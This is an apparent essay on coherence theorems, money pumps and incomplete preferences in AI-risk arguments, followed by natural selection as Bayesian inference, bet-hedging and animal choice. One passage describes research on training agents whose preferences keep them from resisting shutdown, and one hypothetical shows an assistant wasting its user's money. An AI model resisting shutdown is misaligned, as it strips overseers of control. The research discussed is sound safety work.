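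Independence is the axiom people most famously violate. Many would rather have $1 million for certain than an even chance of $3 million, but would rather have a one-in-three chance of $3 million than a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of getting nothing added to each. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice requires the utility of $1 million to be more than half that of $3 million, and the second requires it to be less than half. Continuity implies that however terrible an outcome is, a small enough chance of it is worth taking for an ordinary gain. Gustafsson offers money pumps for the other three axioms but only something close to one for continuity.

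The theorem takes the odds as given, as in a casino. Leonard Savage's theorem also derives the agent's probabilities from preferences over acts, where an act specifies what the agent will get in each possible state of the world. If someone would rather win $100 on rain than $100 on the toss of a coin, they must consider rain more probable than heads. Savage assumed complete and transitive preferences and further conditions such as the sure-thing principle. Under that principle, if two acts give the same results in some states, those results cannot affect which act the agent prefers. He concluded that such an agent acts as if maximising expected utility with a single set of probabilities.

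Savage's conditions rule out a common attitude to unknown odds. One urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and another holds an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whether the winning colour is red or black. No probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this, since it would have to be both below and above one half. Daniel Ellsberg, who made such cases famous, held that people with this attitude need not suffer avoidable losses. In *Money Pumps for Agents Who Are Ambiguity Averse or Ambiguity Seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) prove otherwise for agents with complete preferences.

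Suppose somebody draws a ball from each urn, and a referee will announce whether the colours match. If they match, a bet on a given colour pays the same on either urn. If they don't, red from the known urn wins exactly when black from the unknown urn does, and black from the known urn wins exactly when red from the unknown urn does. So someone who hears "no match" and still prefers the known urn for red must now prefer the unknown urn for black. For at least one colour, the person can therefore foresee that the preference for the known urn will disappear whatever the referee announces. Given a tiny reason to switch urns, the person would switch after the announcement. To prevent that, the person will pay a small fee beforehand to lock in the bet on the known urn, which they could have kept for free by not switching.

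Abraham Wald's complete class theorem links expected utility directly to dominated strategies. Suppose the values of three ways to dress for a walk are:

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 6 | 2 |
| No protection | 0 | 8 |
| Raincoat | 2 | 4 |

Tossing a coin between the umbrella and no protection is worth 3 on average in rain and 5 in dry weather, so it beats the raincoat in both. The raincoat is also not the best choice at any probability of rain. If it were worth 4 in rain and 6 in dry weather instead, no mixture of the other two would beat it in both, and it would be the best choice whenever the probability of rain was between 1/3 and 2/3. Wald's theorem generalises this connection. In finite problems, a policy for acting on observations is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that give every state a positive chance.

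*Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) proves a related result for an observer who sees a whole course of action but doesn't know what information the agent had. The observer can explain the actions as maximising expected payoff, for some beliefs and some information, exactly when the actions are not dominated. Both theorems assume the payoffs and derive the beliefs.

### Elliott Thornley's objection

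Writers on AI risk often combine these results into one claim. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco and San Jose to Oakland wastes a lot of money on taxis. It suggests that the example illustrates a general theorem that any agent without a consistent ordering of outcomes must be using dominated strategies. On this argument, advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility if they avoid dominated strategies.

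In 2023 Elliott Thornley argued that no theorem shows that agents must maximize expected utility to escape avoidable losses. The von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage theorems are not about losses. Dutch book arguments are, but they constrain only beliefs. Wald's theorem does connect losses to expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Money pumps are arguments with debatable assumptions, and Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume complete preferences.

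So a great deal depends on completeness. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the economist Robert Aumann calling it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. An agent that has to choose will choose something, but that doesn't make its preferences complete. It may be indifferent between the options, or it may be unable to rank them. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will take whichever pot gains an eleventh. Someone who cannot rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to rank them when the egg comes with an extra dollar. Thornley calls this inability to rank a preferential gap.

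Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) study reasoning of this kind in *Small amendment arguments*. They conclude that it need not show any problem for rational choice, and that it arguably shows one only if the underlying preferences are complete. If the egg owner's preferences were complete, the owner would have to be indifferent between the album and the egg, and between the album and the egg with a dollar, while preferring the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, which would violate transitivity.

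A possible money pump against gaps works as follows. Let A be the egg, A− the egg less a dollar, and B the album. The agent starts with A. It prefers A to A− but cannot rank B against either.

1. It may swap A for B. Nothing in its preferences forbids this.
2. If it did, it may swap B for A−. Nothing in its preferences forbids this either.

An agent that makes both swaps has lost a dollar for nothing. But unlike the academic, it could have declined either swap without acting against any preference. Thornley proposes that the agent avoid this loss by never choosing anything strictly worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up A, the agent refuses A− and keeps B.

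The policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it knows what offers are coming. Suppose the policy forbade A− when the only other option was some C that the agent liked even less. Then both options at the second step would be worse than A, so an agent that looked ahead would have stopped at the first step.

Critics replied that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. Yudkowsky uses the term more loosely, for any proof that an agent that avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour has some kind of consistency. One critic's example was a theorem about an agent that names the price, positive or negative, at which it would switch between any two situations. If no series of switches can drain the agent's money, its preferences cannot run in a circle. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it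 rules out only circular preferences, which is far less than showing that the agent maximises expected utility. The theorem also assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every switch. The two sides agree about the mathematics, so the important question is whether an agent loses anything by having gaps in its preferences.

Preferences can be incomplete and still have structure. In *The shape of incomplete preferences*, Nau drops completeness from a standard set of axioms and finds that a set of expected-utility rankings, rather than a single ranking, then represents the agent's preferences. The agent prefers one option to another when every ranking in the set places it higher.

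### A money pump for agents with gaps

Gustafsson thinks that gaps do have a price, and constructs a scheme to show it. With the egg and the album, it has four steps:

1. Pay a dollar to keep the egg and leave, or continue.
2. Take the egg less two dollars, or continue.
3. Take the album, or continue.
4. Keep the egg, or take the album less a dollar.

Gustafsson reasons backwards from step 4, where the agent might pick either the egg or the album less a dollar because it cannot rank them. If it continues at step 3, it risks ending with the album less a dollar and can get nothing it prefers to the album, so a cautious agent takes the album. Step 2 is therefore a choice between the egg less two dollars and the album, and the agent might again pick either. If it continues at step 1, it risks ending with the egg less two dollars and can get nothing it prefers to the egg less one dollar. So it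 pays the dollar at step 1, though it could have kept the egg for free by continuing three times and then choosing it.

Thornley's policy blocks this scheme too. An agent that has turned down the album at step 3 will refuse the album less a dollar at step 4, so it can safely continue. Gustafsson rejects such policies because they violate decision-tree separability, the principle that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. By step 4, the agent can no longer get the album it turned down at step 3, and letting that album affect the decision would be like honouring a sunk cost.

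This is a serious argument about what rationality requires, but a weaker basis for predicting what capable agents will do. An agent keeps its dollar if it remembers what it turned down and lets this settle choices its preferences leave open, whereas the agent that obeys separability loses the dollar. If the reason to be coherent is to avoid loss, it is hard to see why an agent should give up a policy that avoids it.

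Gustafsson's version of completeness also requires little of a mind's internal design. An agent doesn't need to store a ranking for every pair of options, just as a calculator doesn't store every sum. It only needs a procedure that would rank any two options if it compared them.

### Committees and contracts

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) models an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee. For example, someone might keep whichever pizza they already have, mushroom or pepperoni, but swap either for a pizza with both toppings. No utility function over toppings describes this person, but a committee does if one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and each can veto any trade. Wentworth argued that a committee like this can represent any consistent set of preferences over finitely many options. His main example was a financial market, which is very hard to exploit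 but generally has no utility function of its own, because its behaviour depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders.

Four years later, Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, took this back. Two friends who share a pizza have these utilities:

| | Sausage | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

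John and David can each veto a trade. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but if they can only get pepperoni by first trading mushroom for anchovy, they get stuck, because John vetoes that trade and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni. They could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto over the trade he would block.

The terms of the contract depend on how often each trade comes up. Suppose that over many evenings the contract would turn 20 mushroom pizzas into anchovy and 60 anchovy pizzas into pepperoni. David would gain 40 points from the first change but lose 60 from the second, so the friends agree that his promise will take effect with a probability of only one in three. On average, 20 pizzas then go from mushroom to anchovy and 20 from anchovy to pepperoni, and each friend gains 20 points. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with such gaps in their preferences have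 a reason to fill them, and that only agents equivalent to utility maximisers have no further contract to sign. They admit that the argument is incomplete. For instance, it assumes that the friends expect the same offers, and that they ignore the future when trading but not when signing the contract.

Thornley answered that the loss comes from this short-sighted use of the veto. If David and John know that a pepperoni offer will follow, they can accept the anchovy pizza as a step towards it, without a contract.

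Thornley's policy does not always protect the agent with gaps under uncertainty. Suppose a coin toss decides the agent's options. After heads, it can choose the egg plus a dollar or the album, and after tails, the egg or the album plus a dollar. Taking the album after heads and the egg after tails violates no preference, and the agent has turned nothing down beforehand, so the policy rules out neither choice. Yet the opposite choices would give the same even chance of egg or album, plus a dollar either way.

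To avoid this loss, the agent has to compare whole plans, including what it will do after each result of the toss. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) proposes a rule that does this and proves that agents with gaps in their preferences who follow it never carry out a dominated plan, even under uncertainty. The proofs cover agents that reconsider their plans at every step and agents that predict their own later choices, while agents that stick to their original plan are safe by construction.

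A commenter on *Invulnerable incomplete preferences* objected that under the rule the agent still completes its preferences, only at the very start. The objection has some merit, because if the agent can also randomise among plans, the reasoning behind Wald's theorem applies again. If no mixture of other plans beats a plan on every one of the agent's utility scales, that plan is the best one for some fixed weighting of those scales. An agent following such a plan acts like an ordinary utility maximiser.

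Petersen answers with the example of a mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't show it preferred hay, because it could equally well have gone for the water. Petersen also considers agents that meet options they had never thought of, and proves that some gaps in their preferences will remain however many choices they face.

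Petersen specifies agents that avoid loss without complete preferences, which is good evidence against the necessity claim for such preferences. It doesn't show that real agents will develop or keep gaps in their preferences, but some researchers are trying to train agents to have them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes work by Cullen and colleagues on agents meant to have preferences only between histories of the same length. The researchers hope that such an agent would not resist being switched off, because it wouldn't prefer a longer history. The agents collect coins in a simple grid world, where pressing a button extends the game. Training rewards them for making each game length equally likely, and for collecting as many coins as they can within each length.

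Ordinary training may work in the opposite direction. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that the people whose judgements train AI systems must usually pick one of two answers and cannot call them incomparable. Their choices would seem to reflect complete preferences even if their actual preferences had gaps.

### Does every behaviour maximise something?

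Thornley objects that avoiding loss doesn't force an agent to maximise expected utility. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that even maximising expected utility doesn't force an agent to behave in any particular way. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace 2021) illustrates Shah's objection with a creature that twitches on the ground. If whatever the creature does in each situation has a utility of 1 and everything else has a utility of 0, the creature maximises utility perfectly. A situation here includes the whole history of the world so far. Similarly, someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home may have wanted a visit, so they haven't necessarily fallen for a money pump.

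Gustafsson faces the same problem. The academic could claim that a professorship is a different outcome when it comes after three trades, and so deny having lost anything. In response, Gustafsson counts two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. That seems sensible, but it relies on a judgement about what an agent may reasonably care about, and the four axioms don't supply that judgement.

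Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A simple toy coherence theorem*, avoid the problem by specifying in advance that only the final state has utility. Their agent moves between states by actions with deterministic results. Suppose it can go from any state to any other, and its policy is always to stay put. If it starts in state 1, staying is optimal only if no final state is better than state 1. The same holds for every other state, so the policy is optimal only if all final states are equally good, in which case the agent's choices don't matter. In general, if an agent sometimes chooses X over Y and sometimes Y over X when both are within reach, its policy can be optimal only if the two lead to equally good final states. The policies that fit no interesting set of values are those whose inconsistencies link all the final states in this way.

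The theorem involves no trader or money pump, and it extends to policies that are only approximately optimal. It also explains when and why Shah's objection works. If the agent could value every step along the way, any policy would be optimal for some set of values. Coherence therefore restricts behaviour only when the agent is acting for the sake of something later. Wentworth and Lorell note that Shah knew the objection was misleading on its own and was using it to make a different point, that an argument from coherence to dangerous AI needs a further premise about what the AI cares about.

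The theorem doesn't refute Thornley, though. Wentworth's pizza eater also stayed put when choosing between mushroom and pepperoni. The theorem shows that no single scale of values makes such a policy optimal, but it doesn't show that the policy wastes anything by the agent's own standards. It also leaves out uncertainty, and according to the paper, the proof fails once the agent is unsure which state it is in.

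Grace replies to Shah that even if coherence rules out no behaviour, it may make some behaviours more likely than others. Suppose an assistant program agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then saves $1 by giving up everything except evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than $5 would have bought. An outsider could invent a utility function for which this was ideal. But if the program is actually driven by wanting its user to have a good membership and to have money, and weighs these inconsistently, then both the program and whoever built it have a reason to change it. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars that look the same from outside. One couple is happy to stay and the other can't agree on where to go, so the second car is more likely to drive off.

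Grace says that under this pressure an agent may correct itself, be corrected by its makers or a selection process, or be outcompeted by more coherent rivals. The resulting agents would probably be more goal-directed and waste less by working against themselves. An agent that had valued a red ball at anything between ten and fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to start valuing one exact sequence of purchases. *Math for AI safety* (2026) also suggests that competition may favour agents that look like maximisers, though it notes that exact maximisation would take unlimited computing power.

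This supports the convergence claim, but only as a tendency of unknown strength. Grace points out that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent, and that the argument may not apply to a creature with nothing like preferences. The strength of the pressure toward coherence depends partly on how the resources needed to find and repair an inconsistency compare with the losses it causes in the situations the agent meets.

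## Natural selection as a learning process

Grace's list of pressures towards coherence includes selection, which can remove an inconsistent agent without anyone noticing the inconsistency. Natural selection is the oldest example. It involves no beliefs, goals or foresight, yet it has produced eyes, wings and seeds that can survive years of drought. It also follows an equation with the same form as Bayes' rule.

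Suppose three types of bacteria make up 50, 30 and 20 percent of a population. The fitness of a type is the average number of descendants each member leaves in the next generation, and here the fitnesses are 1, 2 and 1. To find a type's new share, multiply its old share by its fitness and divide by the average fitness of the population. In symbols,

x′ᵢ = xᵢ × fᵢ / f̄,

where xᵢ is the share of type i, fᵢ its fitness and f̄ the average fitness. Biologists call this the discrete replicator equation. Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, and Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, independently pointed out the match with Bayes' rule:

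| Selection | Bayes' rule | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share before | Probability of the hypothesis before the evidence | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Fitness | Probability of the evidence under the hypothesis | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Share × fitness | Product of the two | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Share after | Probability of the hypothesis after the evidence | 0.385 | 0.462 | 0.154 |

The products add up to 1.3, the average fitness, and dividing each product by it gives the last row. Only the ratios between the fitnesses matter, so hypotheses under which the evidence had probabilities of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4 would end up with the same figures, even though a fitness of 2 could not itself be a probability. After ten generations the second type makes up 99.8 percent of the population.

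Even the guarantee for Solomonoff induction has a counterpart in natural selection. If each type's fitness doesn't depend on the other types, the population is always at least as large as the number of descendants of any one type. So if a type starts as 1 in 1,024, the whole population's growth can lag behind that type's by at most ten doublings, however many generations pass. The proof for the predictor is the same, with probabilities in place of numbers of bacteria.

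The probabilities are shares of a population, and they update as some cells divide more often than others, without any bacterium performing any of the calculation.

### What disturbs the match

The match is exact when organisms reproduce without sex or mutation, the population is so large that chance averages out, and each type's fitness does not depend on how common the types are. Real populations violate all of these conditions.

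Mutation turns some offspring into a different type. If a tenth of each type's offspring mutate, half into each of the other two types, the second type ends the generation with 44.2 percent of the population instead of 46.2. Mutation can also create a type that was absent, whereas Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (Akyıldız, 2017) shows that selection with mutation matches a different calculation, which suits a forecaster who thinks the truth itself may change between observations. A radar operator following an aircraft needs such a method because the aircraft moves between readings. The influence of old readings on these forecasts usually fades exponentially fast, so Akyıldız suggests that evolution is more like tracking than learning. *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics*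 (Pathiraja and Wacker, 2025) proves a similar correspondence for traits that vary continuously, such as height.

Sexual reproduction breaks up successful combinations of genes. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene have some protection against malaria, while people with two copies have a serious disease. Where malaria is common, people with one copy are the fittest, but when two of them have children, on average a quarter of the children inherit two copies and another quarter inherit none. Suchow, Bourgin and Griffiths, in *Evolution in Mind*, note that, strictly speaking, selection optimises average fitness only in organisms with one copy of each gene, when the variation is at a single place in the genome and there is no mutation.

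Chance matters too, and biologists call its effect drift. In a standard model, each member of a new generation copies a random member of the old one, with odds proportional to fitness. A lone mutant twice as fit as everyone else in a large population still has about a 14 percent chance of leaving no offspring. Czégel, Giaffar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Bayes and Darwin* that this model is equivalent to a particle filter, which approximates Bayes' rule with a limited sample of hypotheses. It can also lose the correct hypothesis by chance.

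Fitness may also depend on what the rest of the population does. Suppose each individual meets one other at random. A cooperator leaves three offspring if it meets a cooperator and none if it meets a cheat. A cheat leaves five if it meets a cooperator and one if it meets another cheat. Cheats do better in any mixed population, so they take over, and the average fitness falls from almost 3 to 1. Bayes' rule has no equivalent of this effect, because a hypothesis doesn't predict the evidence any better or worse when it becomes more probable. Harper therefore treats Bayes' rule as a special case of the replicator equation.

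Selection still resembles learning in a weaker way. Some mixes of types are stable, meaning that selection restores them after a small disturbance. Harper proves that a population near such a mix keeps getting closer to it, if we measure distance by the formula for a forecaster's average shortfall under the logarithmic score.

### Selection among groups

Cooperators can still spread if the population lives in groups. In this example, cheats have more offspring than cooperators within each group, but the group with more cooperators grows faster:

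| | Share before | Fitness | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators in group A | 0.40 | 2.0 | 0.533 |
| Cheats in group A | 0.10 | 2.2 | 0.147 |
| Cooperators in group B | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.053 |
| Cheats in group B | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.267 |

Cooperators rise from 50 to 59 percent of the whole population, although their share falls in both groups. *Multilevel selection as Bayesian inference, major transitions in individuality as structure learning* (Czégel, Zachar and Szathmáry, 2019) extends the match with Bayes' rule to such cases by treating each combination of type and group as one hypothesis. A group's fitness is then the average fitness of its members, which is 2.04 for group A and 0.96 for group B.

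Czégel and colleagues also apply the idea to the origin of new kinds of individual, such as the many-celled organisms that formed when single cells joined. Statisticians compare two models by asking how probable each makes the data, averaged over all the settings the model allows. This penalises a model that fits well only at a few settings. Average fitness has the same formula, so Czégel and colleagues interpret cells doing better together as a more complex model winning the comparison. They leave open how a group comes to have inherited properties of its own, which is the hardest part of the biology.

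### Explanation or new name?

Suppose three savings accounts hold $500, $300 and $200, and the second doubles while the others stay the same. The accounts then hold 38.5, 46.2 and 15.4 percent of the money, just like the bacteria, but nobody would say that the accounts had learned something. Iacovacci (2026) makes the general objection in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* that many systems that grow in proportion to their size follow the same equation without performing Bayesian inference. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) brings natural selection, Bayesian updating and many learning algorithms under one equation. The mathematical unity is real, but an equation this general cannot distinguish learning from compound interest.

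Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp (2025), in *Redefining Fitness*, offer the best case that the match between natural selection and learning explains something. Biologists usually define fitness as reproductive success, which makes it circular to say that the fittest types reproduce most. The definition also implies that a well-camouflaged butterfly has a fitness of zero if a bird happens to eat it before it breeds. Bettencourt and colleagues instead treat each type as a model of its surroundings, and define its fitness in an environment as proportional to the probability the model assigns to that environment. They prove that the type with the most accurate model grows fastest in the long run. This turns fitness into a prediction that biologists can check against the frequency of wet years or cold winters.

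The definition doesn't cover every advantage, however. A type's probabilities must add up to 1 over the possible environments, so a type can gain in wet years only by losing in dry ones. A plant that leaves twice as many seeds as its rivals in every kind of year doesn't fit the definition, because no forecast can give every outcome a higher probability than another forecast does.

Iacovacci instead compares each mutation to a small experiment, with the parent as the control. In the bacterial example, selection alone raises the average fitness from 1.3 to 1.462. This gain of 0.162 equals the variance in fitness, 0.21, divided by the average fitness, as a theorem of the statistician Ronald Fisher requires. Mutation then lowers the average by about 0.02, because more offspring mutate out of the fittest type than into it. Iacovacci proves that the total change always splits into these two parts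 when the environment is constant and individuals don't affect one another's fitness. This account includes the process that creates new designs, but it is still an observer's description, because the experiments happen without anyone recording the results.

### Betting on the weather

The comparison with rational choice is more informative when we ask what selection maximises. In a simple version of a model that Dan Cohen published in 1966, in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment*, a desert plant's seeds can either germinate or stay dormant each year. Wet and dry years are equally likely, and all the seeds face the same weather. A seed that germinates leaves four seeds in a wet year and none in a dry one, while a dormant seed always survives.

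If a fraction q of the seeds germinate, the total number of seeds is multiplied by 1 + 3q in a wet year and by 1 − q in a dry one. Over many years about half are wet, so the long-run yearly growth factor is the geometric mean of these two numbers, which is the square root of their product.

| Fraction germinating | Wet year | Dry year | Yearly average | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
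| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 0.667 | 1.333 | 1.155 |
| 1/2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.118 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 0.333 | 1.667 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Germinating every seed gives the highest yearly average but wipes out the lineage in the first dry year. After ten years, a seed has an average of 1,024 descendants, but only because it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of having more than a million. Otherwise it has none. If a third of the seeds germinate each year instead, 1,000 seeds become about 4,200 after ten years, provided five of those years are wet.

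Biologists call this bet-hedging, which means accepting a lower average in exchange for a higher geometric mean. Law and Xue (2023), in *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment*, give the general formula for the best fraction:

q* = (pY − V) / (Y − V),

where p is the chance of a good year, Y the number of seeds from a germinating seed in such a year, and V the chance that a dormant seed survives. With p = 0.5, Y = 4 and V = 1, this gives one third. (If pY is less than V, no seeds should germinate.) As the yield grows, the best fraction approaches the chance of a good year.

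According to *Non-genetic variability* (2020), the ecologist Lawrence Venable analysed 22 years of data from Arizona and found that, as expected, annual desert plants more susceptible to environmental variation germinate a smaller fraction of their seeds.

The result depends on the seeds succeeding or failing together. If each seed faced an independent even chance of success, as when animals graze in scattered places, a large population that germinated every seed would double each year. A single seed has the same odds in both cases, but the best policy for the lineage differs. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2018), in *The fitness value of information*, conclude that under shared risk, selection favours lineages that behave as if they were maximising the expected logarithm of growth. In expected-utility terms, the utility of a year's growth is its logarithm. Total loss has a utility of minus infinity,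 so such a lineage never risks everything.

Gamblers have the same problem. If a bet returns four times the stake with probability one half, a gambler who stakes everything each time will soon be broke. The gambler's money grows fastest in the long run if he stakes a third of it each time. The money staked corresponds to the seeds that germinate. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) introduced this policy for a gambler who receives tips over a communication channel. At fair odds, the fastest rate at which the gambler's money can grow equals the rate at which the channel transmits information.

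Bergstrom and Lachmann apply this result to biology with a case in which each organism must develop for either wet or dry conditions, and dies if the weather doesn't match. The best policy is to make the fraction of wet-weather offspring equal to the chance of a wet year, whatever the payoffs. This is because the lineage's growth, measured in doublings, equals the logarithmic score of a forecaster who announced that fraction as a probability, plus a constant. If 80 percent of years are wet, a lineage with 99 percent wet-weather offspring falls behind the best one by 0.62 doublings a year.

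Information about the weather has a definite value too. When wet and dry years are equally likely, a cue that is right 80 percent of the time carries 0.278 bits, the same as the sensor in the locker example. A lineage that makes the best use of the cue gains 0.278 doublings a year, or about 21 percent more growth. In less extreme cases, the gain can be smaller than the information. A perfect forecast carries one bit but adds only 0.79 doublings a year to the desert plant's growth, because dormancy already protects the plant from the worst years.

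A seed's age can serve as such a cue, without any sense organ. Law and Xue simulated plants in a climate where bad spells lasted about five years. Seeds that germinated during a bad spell left no descendants, so the ages of the surviving seeds carried information about how far the current spell had progressed. Lineages whose germination fraction depended on seed age grew faster than lineages that used the same fraction for all ages. When each year's weather was independent of the last, age carried no information and a fixed fraction was best.

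In these models, the amount of information any lineage has limits how fast it can grow, which is a biological version of the standard claim. Selection also moves populations towards that limit in the models, at least when the right variants exist and the climate stays the same. But a plant can reach the limit with a seed coat that delays germination in two thirds of its seeds each year, without representing the weather at all.

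Even in simple models, survival depends on more than long-run growth. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, simulated populations that started with 100 individuals. They held geometric mean fitness at 0.95, which leads to eventual extinction, and varied how much growth fluctuated. Populations with larger fluctuations were more likely to be alive after 100 generations. In another simulation, the safest policy depended on how many generations passed before they counted survivors. The best policy therefore depends on the time span chosen, and natural selection doesn't specify one.

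### What selection can find in the time available

The replicator equation describes only how the shares of existing types change. With two variants at each of 1,000 places in a genome, there are about 10³⁰¹ possible types, so almost none of them have ever existed. The best type may never appear, even if it would easily outcompete the others once it did.

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a model of what natural selection can achieve in a feasible amount of time. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) describes it as a theory that treats evolution as an algorithm. In the model, an organism is a rule that gives one of two responses to every situation, such as making an enzyme or not, depending on which chemicals are present. An ideal rule gives the best response every time, and an organism's performance measures how often its responses match the ideal rule's.

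In each generation, an organism produces a limited number of mutants whose rules differ slightly from its own, and each mutant meets a limited number of situations. If any mutants perform clearly better than the parent, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, a mutant that performs about as well replaces it. Valiant calls a family of ideal rules evolvable if this process can get close to any rule in the family without the number of generations, mutants or situations growing explosively as the rules get larger.

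Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that what can evolve in this sense is exactly what a learner could learn from correlations alone. Such a learner can propose a rule and find out roughly how often it agrees with the right answer, but never sees an individual case. Selection works under the same restriction, because survival depends on overall performance and doesn't reveal which responses were mistakes. *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) states the two theorems behind Feldman's result.

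An example shows how severe this restriction can be. Suppose there are 100 chemical signals, each present half the time, independently of the others. If the organism should respond only when three particular signals are all present, a rule that checks for one of the three is already better than chance, so selection can improve it step by step. Now suppose the organism should instead respond when an odd number of signals in some particular set are present. A rule of this kind based on the wrong set agrees with the ideal exactly half the time, even if the set is wrong by only one signal. Nearly correct rules therefore have no advantage over other wrong ones, and there are about 10³⁰ sets to try. A learner who could see individual cases with the correct responses would need only a little over 100 of them to find the set by solving simultaneous equations.

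*A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (Feldman, 2010) also found that the model allows more than researchers had expected, including many processes in which performance improves steadily. The model shows that selection can lack a feasible route to an optimum that a learner can easily find from examples. But nobody knows how often organisms face problems like the odd-number rule, so the model doesn't show that selection has missed much in practice.

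Selection also cannot favor a mutation for its future benefits. If two mutations each reduce fitness by 5 percent alone but raise it by 20 percent together, selection tends to remove each before the other appears. A lineage may still acquire both by chance, especially in a large population.

The recurrent laryngeal nerve is a result of this short-sightedness. It connects the brain to the larynx, or voice box. On the left side it runs down into the chest, passes under the main artery from the heart and comes back up the neck, a detour of several metres in a giraffe. In the fish from which mammals descend, the corresponding nerve took a fairly direct route past an artery near the gills. As necks grew longer and the heart moved down into the chest, the nerve stayed looped under the artery and grew longer too. Each small increase in length did little harm, while rerouting the nerve would have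 required a large change in how the embryo develops. An engineer could see the shorter route at once, but selection, which also produced the human brain, can only favour variants that actually occur.

### Organisms as agents with goals

Biologists often predict what an organism will do by asking what it should do if it wanted to leave as many descendants as possible. The biologist Alan Grafen thinks that selection justifies this practice. In a series of papers he calls the formal Darwinism project, he connects the equations for changing gene frequencies with the mathematics of an agent choosing its best option. Roughly, if every organism is already doing as well as it can by the right measure of fitness, selection will not change the gene frequencies and no available alternative can spread, and if both of those conditions hold, the organisms are acting like maximising agents.

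Bet-hedging seems to be a counterexample, but Grafen resolves it by measuring offspring relative to the rest of the population. A desert seed that germinates leaves four seeds in a wet year and none in a dry one, while a dormant seed leaves only itself. If wet and dry years are equally likely, a germinating seed leaves two seeds on average, so dormancy looks like a mistake. But when a third of the seeds germinate, the population doubles in a wet year and shrinks to two thirds in a dry one. A germinating seed then has a relative success of 4/2 = 2 in a wet year and 0 in a dry one, and a dormant seed has 1/2 in a wet year and 1 ÷ 2/3 = 1.5 in a dry one. Both average 1, so neither does better. If more than a third germinated, dormancy would do better, and if fewer did, germination would.

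So an observer can treat the seed as an agent that maximises its expected share of the next generation, but the value of leaving four seeds then depends on how many the rest of the population leaves. Grafen's results also describe populations in which selection can make no further improvement with the available options, but they don't show that real populations reach that condition.

The philosopher Samir Okasha is more cautious. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), he distinguishes treating an organism as an agent from treating natural selection as an agent that chooses the best designs. He is more critical of the second, since selection often fails to maximise anything, as when cheats spread. He thinks the first can be justified, but only if the organism has what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that its evolved traits all contribute to a single goal. An organism can meet this condition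 without having beliefs or desires, or making choices that satisfy the axioms of expected utility.

The traits of some organisms don't all serve one goal. A male mouse normally passes each of its two copies of a gene to about half of its offspring. Some mice carry a stretch of DNA called the t haplotype, which disables sperm that lack it, so a male with one copy can pass it to 90 percent or more of its offspring. Males with two copies usually die before birth or are sterile. The t haplotype therefore spreads at the expense of the mouse's other genes.

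## Animals and simple rules that succeed while breaking the axioms

An animal's choices may be inconsistent even if its genes all serve one goal. If each food had a fixed value to the animal, its preferences would be transitive, and adding a third, poorer food would not change its preference between the first two. Economists call the second condition "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which is different from the independence axiom for lotteries. Biologists have found violations of both conditions in animals that feed themselves well.

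The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with no brain. It flows towards food and away from bright light, which damages it. The biologists Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman let slime moulds choose between food with 3 percent oatmeal in the dark and food with 5 percent oatmeal under a bright light. According to National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans*, the slime moulds chose each equally often. When the researchers added a food with 1 percent oatmeal in the dark, few chose it, but about 80 percent went to the 3 percent food and about 20 percent to the 5 percent food.

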